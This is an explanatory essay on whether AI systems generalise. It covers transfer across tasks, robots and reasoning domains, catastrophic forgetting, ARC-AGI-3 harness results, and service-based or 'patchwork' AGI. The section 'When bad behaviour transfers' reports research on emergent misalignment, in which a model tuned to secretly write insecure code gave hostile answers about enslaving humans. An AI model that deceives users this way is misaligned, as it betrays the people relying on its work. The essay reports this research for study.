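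Demis Hassabis thought that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". According to Kahn, he wanted systems that learn from a few examples, keep learning, remember for longer, and reason and plan better. This list leaves open whether a new component or a better-trained single model will supply the missing abilities.

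## Does training one model on many tasks produce transfer between them?

A single model could become more general by learning more tasks in two ways, which look alike from outside. It may learn many separate skills, or its skills may improve one another, as knowing Spanish helps a person learn Portuguese. The difference matters most on tasks the model was not trained for.

Researchers can test for transfer by changing the training data. If a model trained on 100 tasks scores 70 on one of them, and a model trained on that task alone also scores 70, the skills coexist without transfer. If the broad model instead scores 80, and its score falls back to 70 when researchers retrain it without one of the other tasks, the transfer came from that task.

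### Gato

The best-known early attempt at a single general-purpose model is DeepMind's Gato, introduced in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). One network with 1.18 billion parameters played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It learned mainly by imitation, from text, images and recordings of specialist programs. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist program for that task scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 simulated control tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games.

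These figures measure breadth, not transfer. If anything, the Atari results suggest that sharing a network reduced performance, because an agent of the same size trained only on Atari beat human scores in 44 games.

DeepMind tested transfer separately, on four tasks it had kept out of the training data. It trained smaller versions of Gato on different selections of data, then gave each version a limited number of demonstrations of the new task.

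- For swinging up a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly task, training on everything worked best, and training on closely related tasks came next. Training only on text and images didn't help with the pole and made the assembly task worse.
- For collecting apples in a 3D world, data from the same kind of world was enough. Text and images helped too, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural.
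- For Atari boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to do better than every pretrained version.

Gato learned to stack a blue block on a green one with 60% success after 500 demonstrations, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. But its earlier training had included a robot stacking red blocks on blue ones, so this is near transfer. Two years later, *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), which describes a similar agent, reported that its developers knew of no work demonstrating transfer across domains in such systems.

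### Robots that learn from other robots

Roboticists want transfer because recordings of robots at work are scarce and each laboratory has few of its own. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) describes a project that pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. The researchers used data from nine kinds of robot arm to train two models, the small RT-1-X and the much larger RT-2-X, which started as a model trained on web text and images.

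On five small datasets, RT-1-X, which was trained on data from many robots, succeeded 50% more often on average than the contributing laboratories' own methods. But where a robot already had plenty of data, the same network did better without the other robots' data. On Google's robot, it scored 92% when trained on that robot's data alone and 73% when trained on the mixture. The larger RT-2-X scored 91% with the mixture, so RT-1-X was probably too small to learn from so many robots at once.

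The best evidence of transfer comes from an experiment that removed data. The researchers tested Google's robot on skills missing from its own data but present in recordings of another robot, the WidowX.

| Robot data used to train the model | Success on the WidowX skills |
|---|---|
| Google's robot only | 27.3% |
| All robots except the main WidowX dataset | 42.8% |
| All robots | 75.8% |

About two-thirds of the improvement (33 of 48.5 points) depended on the dataset that contained the skills. This is transfer from one body to another, but the tasks were much the same. On unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, adding the other robots' data made no difference (62% without it, 61% with).

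Transfer from web data was more surprising, because reading captions and moving a gripper seem to have little in common. A smaller version of RT-2-X scored 48.7% on the WidowX skills when it started from a model trained on web text and images, and 0% when it started from random parameters. Web training can help because a robot has to recognise a cup to follow an instruction to lift it.

Later work contains examples of both coexistence and transfer. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey, describes CrossFormer, one network that controls 20 kinds of robot, including arms, quadrotors and four-legged machines. CrossFormer performs as well as specialist models tailored to each robot, as we would expect if its skills coexisted without transfer. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a model trained on one robot arm succeeded 63.9% of the time on that arm and 62.2% on a different arm with an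 extra joint. Its designers had already removed much of the difference between the two arms by having the model specify where the gripper should go rather than how each joint should turn.

Sharing data between robots can also hurt performance. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), joint training helped four-legged robots, which supplied most of the data, but made two-legged robots perform much worse when the data included many poor attempts. This harm disappeared when the recordings came from experts. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) describes earlier results on handling objects as mixed.

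Success rates also leave out the work engineers do on each new robot. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) list calibrating the controls, making steady contact with objects, and stopping safely after a failure. A plan such as "lift the cup" carries over to a hand with a different number of fingers, but the grasp may not.

### Games and computer programs

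Games let researchers test transfer without building hardware. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats skill at one game, skill at many games and success at an unseen game as separate achievements. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher than that of models trained from scratch. This is a relative improvement, so a success rate of 40% would rise to 61% at most.

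*Game-TARS* (2025) reports near-human or better scores on most of the unseen browser games it tested. However, the model's score for each game is the best of at least five attempts, which overstates typical performance if the model plays inconsistently.

Training specialists first can produce a better generalist than training one model on everything from the start. *SEAgent* (2025) describes an agent that learns to operate computer programs by practice. A model trained on all the programs together did worse than specialists trained on one program each. But a model that first learned to imitate the specialists' successes, then practised on all the programs, beat the specialists' combined performance. That is better evidence of transfer than matching them would be.

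### Training in one domain and testing in others

Language models allow much better controlled experiments, because researchers can train many copies of the same model, each on a different subject. Most of these studies use reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If 4 out of 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.

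Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on six domains, using 3,000 questions from each. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training questions came from another domain. Scores in logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables rose mostly when the model trained on that same domain.

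Training in other domains improved scores on easy mathematics and coding tests much more than on harder tests in the same subjects. Training the smaller model only on harder mathematics problems, rather than on a mixture of difficulties, raised its score on a difficult mathematics competition by 5.9 points but lowered its score on an easy coding test by 9.2 points.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on mathematics, science, logic or assorted puzzles raised its mathematics score by 18 to 26 points. Its logic score depended much more on the training subject. The logic test consisted of knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some speakers always tell the truth and others always lie. Training on such puzzles raised the score from 21% to 97.7%, while training on the other subjects raised it only to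 between 26% and 33%. A separate table gives 88.1% for a model trained only on logic, which is still far above the scores from training on other subjects.

Broader transfer appears in *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of over 100 kinds of automatically generated problems. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on games raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score by 29.1 percentage points and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. But scores on ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, fell by about 2 points after training on either algebra or games.

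The gain from games is odd because the model barely learned to play them. In a related experiment, training on games raised the score on a game the model hadn't practised from 0% to only 3.3%. If the model had learned a powerful new way of reasoning from games, it should have helped with other games at least as much as with algebra. Practice at working through any problem may instead have helped the model use algebra it already knew.

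Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, complicate the idea that simulation needs its own training. In their experiments with small models, training on tables raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for the same amount of training on mathematics. Mathematics, which developers use most for this kind of training, was among the least useful sources for other domains. How transferable a subject looks therefore depends partly on which sources researchers try.

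They also used the link between gradients and transfer to choose training data. Their method repeatedly compares the directions of the gradients from different domains and trains more on domains whose gradients align with the rest. It raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points compared with a method that considered only how fast the model was learning each domain.

### Mathematics, puzzles and code

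Training a model on mathematics can improve its puzzle solving but worsen its programming. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a set of mathematics problems. Its average puzzle score rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, while its average coding score fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. Training it on CountDown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, cut the coding score to 29.6%.

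The individual tests make this harder to interpret. After training on the first set of mathematics problems, the model's score rose from 70% to 82% on one coding test and fell from 65% to 39% on the other. A general loss of programming ability should have lowered both scores.

Most of the puzzle gain came from one test, on which the original model scored 0.3%. Mathematics training raised that score to 21%, and code training raised it to 31%. A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions scored 32% without either kind of training. So the original model could probably already solve many of these puzzles, and training on either subject taught it to present its answers properly. Li and colleagues trace some of the losses after code training to answers in the wrong format.

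Learning the answer format can't explain the whole improvement, because training on the same mathematics problems raised the score on knights-and-knaves puzzles from 10% to 25% in the version of the model that already followed instructions. Studies of transfer should therefore start from a model that can already answer in the required form.

### The order of training

Yang, Wang and colleagues also trained their model on several subjects one after another. The order made a large difference, as this table shows.

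| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each subject | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

Compared with training on science alone, training on mathematics first raised the science score by 2.5 points, while training on mathematics afterward lowered it by 12.9 points. Transfer therefore depends on the order of training as well as on which subject affects which.

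Logic came last in the worst order, so forgetting can't explain its low score. Training on the earlier subjects must have made the model learn logic less well. Mixing the subjects avoided this problem, and the mixed model slightly beat the average of the three specialists. Its advantage came mainly from logic, though, and it was a little worse at mathematics. Cheng, Hao and colleagues likewise found that a mixture of their six domains matched or beat training on a single domain.

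### The same data, two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but other abilities often improved in one model and declined in the other. The table gives each model's scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
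| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 → 25.2 | 17.4 → 21.8 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Questions about a passage | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

These results rule out any simple list of which subjects help which. However, Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not, which may explain Qwen's very low starting score on questions about a passage.

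Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the differences by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. In their simplified mathematical model, training on one problem changes how often the learner chooses each strategy, and the change carries over to a new problem to the extent that the learner represents the two problems alike:

new chance of a strategy ∝ old chance × (its growth on the training problem)<sup>*c*</sup>

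The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *c* measures the overlap between the two problems. Suppose training raises the chance of checking every case from 20% to 60%, and lowers the chance of applying a known rule from 80% to 40%. Training has then multiplied the first chance by 3 and the second by ½. On a new problem where the learner used each strategy half the time and *c* is 1, the chances become proportional to 1.5 and 0.25, or 86% and 14%. This helps if the new problem requires checking every case and hurts if it requires the rule. If *c* is 0, the chances on the new problem stay at 50% each.

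Two models can therefore react differently to the same data because they started with different preferences or because they differ in which problems they treat as similar. The theory fits the results, but the researchers didn't run the much stronger test of measuring *c* in Qwen or Gemma and using it to predict the gains and losses in the table.

### Did pretraining already supply the skill?

Several of these teams suggest that training in another domain mostly brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining, when it learned to predict huge amounts of text. That text contains a lot of mathematics and code but fewer knights-and-knaves puzzles. On this account, a little practice at almost any kind of reasoning makes existing mathematical knowledge easier to use, but it can't add knowledge the model lacks.

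*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides good support for this account. Training on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. The chat prompts can hardly have taught the model much new mathematics. Training on answers that a computer could check gave only limited gains on open-ended writing, so transfer was weaker in that direction.

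Another way to test the account is to let the original model try each problem many times. If it eventually solves the problem, it already had the ability and training only made success more frequent. Cheng, Huang and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem. Mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME competition from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 90% of the problems and the trained one 83%. That gap is only two of the competition's 30 problems, but the original model could clearly solve most of the 30 without the training.

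A task called BoxNet gave the opposite result. Mathematics training raised the share of problems that Qwen solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that their trained models could solve logic puzzles that the original models didn't solve in any sampled attempt. Even this doesn't prove that training created a new ability, because the training may have made an extremely rare success common enough to observe.

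The same problem affects attempts to count new strategies. For each of 240 questions, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared 16 answers Qwen gave before training with 16 it gave after. In 12.7% of the later answers, Qwen used a strategy that didn't appear among the earlier ones. But a strategy that the original model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance (0.98<sup>16</sup>) of not appearing in 16 answers.

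Pretraining probably explains much of the transfer to mathematics, though these studies didn't measure how much of each subject was in the pretraining data and instead relied on what such data usually contains. Pretraining doesn't easily explain why training on tables has a large effect on simulation, since both are thought to be poorly covered in the data. Tables and simulated programs may share a useful procedure, such as keeping track of values step by step.

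There is more direct evidence that procedures can transfer. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) taught models to write and run short programs while solving mathematics problems, then tested them on three sets of science and general questions. Giving the 7-billion-parameter model the tool without this training lowered its average score from 44.7% to 38.7%, because the model hadn't learned to use it. After the mathematics training, the average was 53.2%. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 51.8% without the tool to 62.0% after training. Many of the questions involve calculation, so the skill didn't transfer very far, but knowing when to run a program is useful in many subjects.

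Whether later training creates an ability or brings out one from pretraining may not matter for a definition of AGI based on breadth, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do on surprise tasks. If transfer depends on pretraining, adding more subjects to the later training won't help much with a task unlike anything in the pretraining text.

### When bad behaviour transfers

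*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some* warned in 2024 that a general agent might carry behaviour from one domain into another where it doesn't belong, such as aggression from a video game into the real world. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a clear example in a language model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

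In control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same kind of insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something broader than how to write bad code, perhaps to act like somebody who would secretly harm a user. Pretraining text includes plenty of malicious characters, so the later training may again have brought out something already present in the model.

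Even harmless training examples can cause unwanted transfer. After Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on ordinary mathematics problems, its score on one test of when to refuse harmful requests fell from 74.0% to 66.3%. Gemma's score fell less, from 77.1% to 75.9%.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on a new task can also erase an old skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even in a network with two parameters, *u* and *v*. Task A has the loss (*u* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, which doesn't depend on *v*. Task B has the loss (*u* + *v* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. After training on A, *u* is 1 and *v* is 0. Gradient descent on B then lowers both parameters equally until *u* is 0 and *v* is −1. B's loss is then 0, but A's has risen from 0 to 1.

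The network could fit both tasks, because *u* = 1 and *v* = −2 would give zero loss on each. Training did not find this solution because the loss for B contains no information about A.

How much a model forgets depends on how it learns the new task. Besides using reinforcement learning, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained both models to imitate a larger Qwen model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. Imitation lowered Gemma's score on a coding test from 30.5% to 8.9%, whereas reinforcement learning left it at 30.8%. Their theory suggests this is because reinforcement learning rewards every strategy that gives the right answer, so the model can keep its old preferences among them. Imitation favours only the strategy in the worked solution, even if the model already had a different one that worked.

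The size of the difference is uncertain, because the imitation runs used a learning rate 50 times as high. Some of the forgetting may also be superficial. After imitation, Qwen's score on one science test fell from 42% to exactly zero, while its score on a harder science test rose from 42% to 56%. Qwen probably failed to finish its answers on the first test or give them in the expected form, since a model that had lost its scientific knowledge couldn't have improved on the harder one.

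### What continual learning can recover

Continual learning is the attempt to learn new tasks without losing old ones. The simplest method, replay, mixes examples of old tasks into the new training. In the two-parameter network, adding A's loss to B's would lead gradient descent to the solution that suits both. The mixed training in the experiment with mathematics, science and logic is the extreme case of replay, with all the old data available throughout. But replay requires keeping the old data, and the amount to store and replay grows with every task.

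Another method protects the parameters that matter most to earlier tasks. A well-known version, from *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), penalizes changes to each parameter in proportion to an estimate of how much the old task depends on it. In the example, only changes to *u* would be penalized, so training on B would move *v* to −2 and leave *u* at 1. This works less well in a large network, where many tasks depend on the same parameters and the estimates are rough.

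Developers can also freeze the original network and add a small set of new parameters for each task. This preserves the old skills as long as the system uses the right set for each task. However, training on later tasks can't improve performance on earlier ones, so the result is closer to a collection of separate skills than to a learner whose skills improve each other.

Some newer methods train a model on its own answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite research that attributes much of reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to this practice, since a model trained on its own answers tends to stay closer to its earlier behaviour. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to learning from demonstrations. The model performs a task better than usual when its prompt includes a demonstration, so they use it to teach a copy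 of itself that hasn't seen the demonstration. They report that one model learned several skills in succession this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

Teaching tasks in a good order can also prevent much of the damage. In the three-subject experiment, the best order closed about 83% of the gap between the worst order and mixed training. A developer can plan the order of a training run, but a system that learns on the job has to take tasks as they arrive. Several skills is also a short sequence compared with what a system would learn over a working life, and preserving old skills doesn't ensure that they will help with the next one.

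## Does a model with its tools, or a group of systems, count as one general intelligence?

Continual learning methods are meant to store new skills in a network's parameters. A system can also leave its parameters unchanged and store what it learns elsewhere, such as in notes, a record of its past actions, or programs it has written. This avoids catastrophic forgetting, but it makes it harder to identify what is being tested. If a model succeeds only with a notebook and a code interpreter, the success could be credited to the model or to the model and its tools together. The same problem arises when several models work together.

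The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, because its organisers tested one model with and without a better memory.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test has 135 games. The foundation publishes 25, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for a competition. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square, but gets no instructions, so it has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. In one game, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan several runs so that the ghosts hold switches open.

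*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains how the designers kept the games different. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This is a practical version of measuring how related two tasks are by the length of the shortest program. Within a game, however, later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player has to carry over what it has learned.

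The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each game. It considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model's score for the level is:

(baseline ÷ model's actions)<sup>2</sup>

The score can't exceed 115%, and a level the model doesn't finish scores zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a model finishes the first five levels of a six-level game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each. It scores 25% on each of those levels and 0.25 × 15/21, or about 18%, for the game. If it had matched the baseline on those five levels, it would have scored 71%.

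When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline leaves out people who got stuck, so a score near 100% is well above what a typical person achieved.

### From below 1% to 100%

The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what an action did without working out how to use it. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris and Breakout. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then failed the second level, where the theory no longer worked.

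Scores rose quickly from July. The table shows some of the main results, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*. It includes the harness (the software around the model) where ARC Prize or a news report identifies it.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
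| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not listed |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not listed |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

ARC Prize defines the Standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the older parts of a long conversation, a technique called compaction. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, is the source for the information about GPT-6.2 Astra's harness.

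Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. The article's title still overstates the harness's role, since changing the model alone raised the score by 55 points and changing the harness added another 37.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

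ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The comparison is in effect an experiment on two parts of the system, memory and reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
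| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the Standard harness, but effort hardly matters with the adapter. Astra scores 96.7% with the adapter and effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum effort and no adapter. A model that forgets its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again at every move, so extra thinking partly makes up for poor memory. But the adapter scores are so close to 100% that more effort couldn't have raised them much. In harder games, effort might still help a model with a good memory.

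Oddly, Astra's score in the Standard column is 18 points higher at no effort than at low effort. This is possibly because, with private reasoning turned off, Astra does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do that thinking privately and then lose it. ARC Prize doesn't report testing this explanation, and its policy is to run each evaluation once, so some of the difference could be chance.

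The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the adapter's two features. With effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still adds 61.5 points. That gain may come mainly from keeping a better history of the game. OpenAI found in July that the official harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One board takes 4,096 characters, so the limit allows about 42 boards, and many games take well over a hundred moves.

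Better memory also made Astra faster and cheaper. On the combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. It still cost more than human testers. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's advantage over people was that it needed less experience. In the adapter run at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

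### Tools the model writes for itself

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra built a new set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, predict the effects of moves, search for a route and plan ahead. In a maze game with guards, it began with maze_solver.py, then wrote a program for combat and another to predict patrol movements. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

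These programs combine methods much as designers of hybrid systems recommend, although no designer chose the combination for that game. A neural network proposes the rules of the game, a symbolic program applies them exactly, and a search algorithm finds a plan. Astra did something similar in its notes even without a code interpreter, inventing a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms.

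In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their harness, which saves every action and resulting board in a log that the model searches with code. The model's instructions are only about 30 lines long. To measure what each tool contributes, they tested GPT-5.5 on the 25 public games, giving it the log and then adding tools one at a time.

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
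| Adding text search | 27.2% |
| Adding Python | 38.3% |
| Adding tools for writing and editing files | 41.2% |

Python helped the most, but the log also mattered. With the full set of tools but no log, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%. Fox and colleagues also deleted everything the model had written after each call, including its notes and programs. This barely changed the score when the model had the log (40.7%), but without the log the score fell to 19.9%. The model seems able to do without its saved programs as long as it has a complete record from which to rebuild them.

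In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time. With this log, GPT-5.5 wrote its own simulation of the game without being told to, and searched the simulation for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five attempts with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

Other teams told the model which methods to combine. A harness called WorldModeler gives GPT-5.5 about 600 lines of instructions on building and updating a simulator, along with helper programs and two assistant agents. It scored 45.1% in one run, compared with an average of 41.2% over five runs for PRO-LONG, which used about a sixth of the tokens. A harness called Schema, also designed around simulation and search, scored 84.4% with newer Claude models, compared with 82.1% for PRO-LONG, taking the better of two attempts in each case. The designed combinations scored slightly higher, but a model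 that chose its own methods achieved most of their success. This adds to the evidence from mathematics for giving a model general tools and letting it decide how to use them.

The model's parameters don't change while it plays, so all of this learning happens in its working context, its log and its programs. Fox and colleagues also start every ARC-AGI-3 game with an empty workspace. What the model learns on level 1 can help on level 6, but a maze program it writes in one game isn't available in the next. The test therefore shows that a model with tools can learn quickly, but not that it accumulates skills across many tasks.

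Fox and colleagues tested memory between games on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game in which death ends the attempt. GPT-5.6 played five games in a row in the same dungeon. Its best scores averaged 24.5% when it kept the log from earlier games, compared with 13.5% for an agent without the log. This is near transfer, but it occurs without further training.

### Whether memory and tools belong to the test-taker

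One view is that a test of general intelligence should give the model as little help as possible, because some of the intelligence it measures may otherwise come from the people who designed the harness. The foundation's early experiments support this concern. It hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With an early harness from Fox and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The first score alone could have made the system look far more general than it was.

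For this reason, *ARC-AGI-3* originally ruled out harnesses for official scores. It compares the model to a person who takes a test without training, strategy advice or external tools. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

OpenAI took the other view in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). Its engineers had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but did badly at simple puzzle games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them. When the engineers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that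 these settings match how it trains its models and how people use them in its products, and that a test never measures a model in isolation.

This also casts doubt on ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5. The model kept returning to ideas such as Tetris and Pong, so ARC Prize thought it had trouble settling on a theory of the game. If the harness was deleting the model's reasoning, some of that indecision may have occurred because the model no longer had access to its earlier reasoning.

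In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. But he accepted general settings that are "available to all API users", as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that differences between companies' settings could make comparisons less equal. ARC Prize adopted much the same position in September, when it began to publish results from both harnesses.

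Even when the settings are reported, people can still compare scores from different sets of games. The Decoder compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. This is hard to correct for because ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its March paper but as harder in its current testing policy.

Chollet's line is sensible for memory. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and the human testers kept their memories from one move to the next. A person who forgot every plan after one step would also do badly. The 99.9% score is therefore better for comparing Astra with people, and the 62.7% score is better for comparing it with earlier models.

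A code interpreter is a harder case because, although it also contains no knowledge of the games, the human testers didn't have one. ARC Prize therefore treats PRO-LONG scores as the joint performance of a model and its tools. That is right for a comparison with those testers, but a definition of AGI based on paid work should allow the interpreter, since most office workers have computers.

The boundary between a model and its harness may become impossible to identify. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own products. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first used with GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into o1. Customers who use a model through a company's servers can't see which parts are neural network and which are ordinary software. If the boundary can move without changing what the system does, it is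 a poor basis for deciding whether the system is intelligent.

### Intelligence as a collection of services

Some researchers expect general intelligence to come from many systems working together. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls his version "comprehensive AI services". Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that produces a limited result for some task, using limited resources and time. A translation service, for example, takes a document, returns a translation and stops. An AGI agent, as people usually imagine it, would instead pursue open-ended goals indefinitely.

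A collection of AI services is general if it includes a service for every task, even if each service is narrow. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), Drexler said that the C in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) "does the work of the G in AGI". The collection can supply agents as products, but agents don't run it.

This resembles the earlier example of ten thousand specialist models, which could do well on every listed task but included none that could handle a new task. In Drexler's account, though, the services can include AI research and development, so the collection can develop a service for a new task.

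The answer works only if development is fast enough. A typical human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes, so a collection that needed a month to train a specialist for each game would eventually become broad but would learn far more slowly than people. Astra's game-specific programs are a small example of much faster development, since the model wrote narrow services such as a maze solver during the game. But a component that can quickly develop a service for almost any task already has most of the ability that "general" refers to. The more new tasks Drexler's collection can handle, the more its development service looks like a general system itself.

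### Patchwork AGI

The Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is AGI by itself. In its example, four agents produce a financial report. One coordinates the work and sends another to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then writes the report, which none of them could have produced alone.

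The argument is partly economic. The most powerful model is too expensive for many tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialists and need some way to coordinate them. A better coordinating agent could suddenly make the whole network much more capable. Tomašev and colleagues also think a patchwork could work without a central coordinator if agents can find one another and exchange or buy skills. In that case, AGI would be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also describes general ability as a property of the network that no individual agent needs to have.

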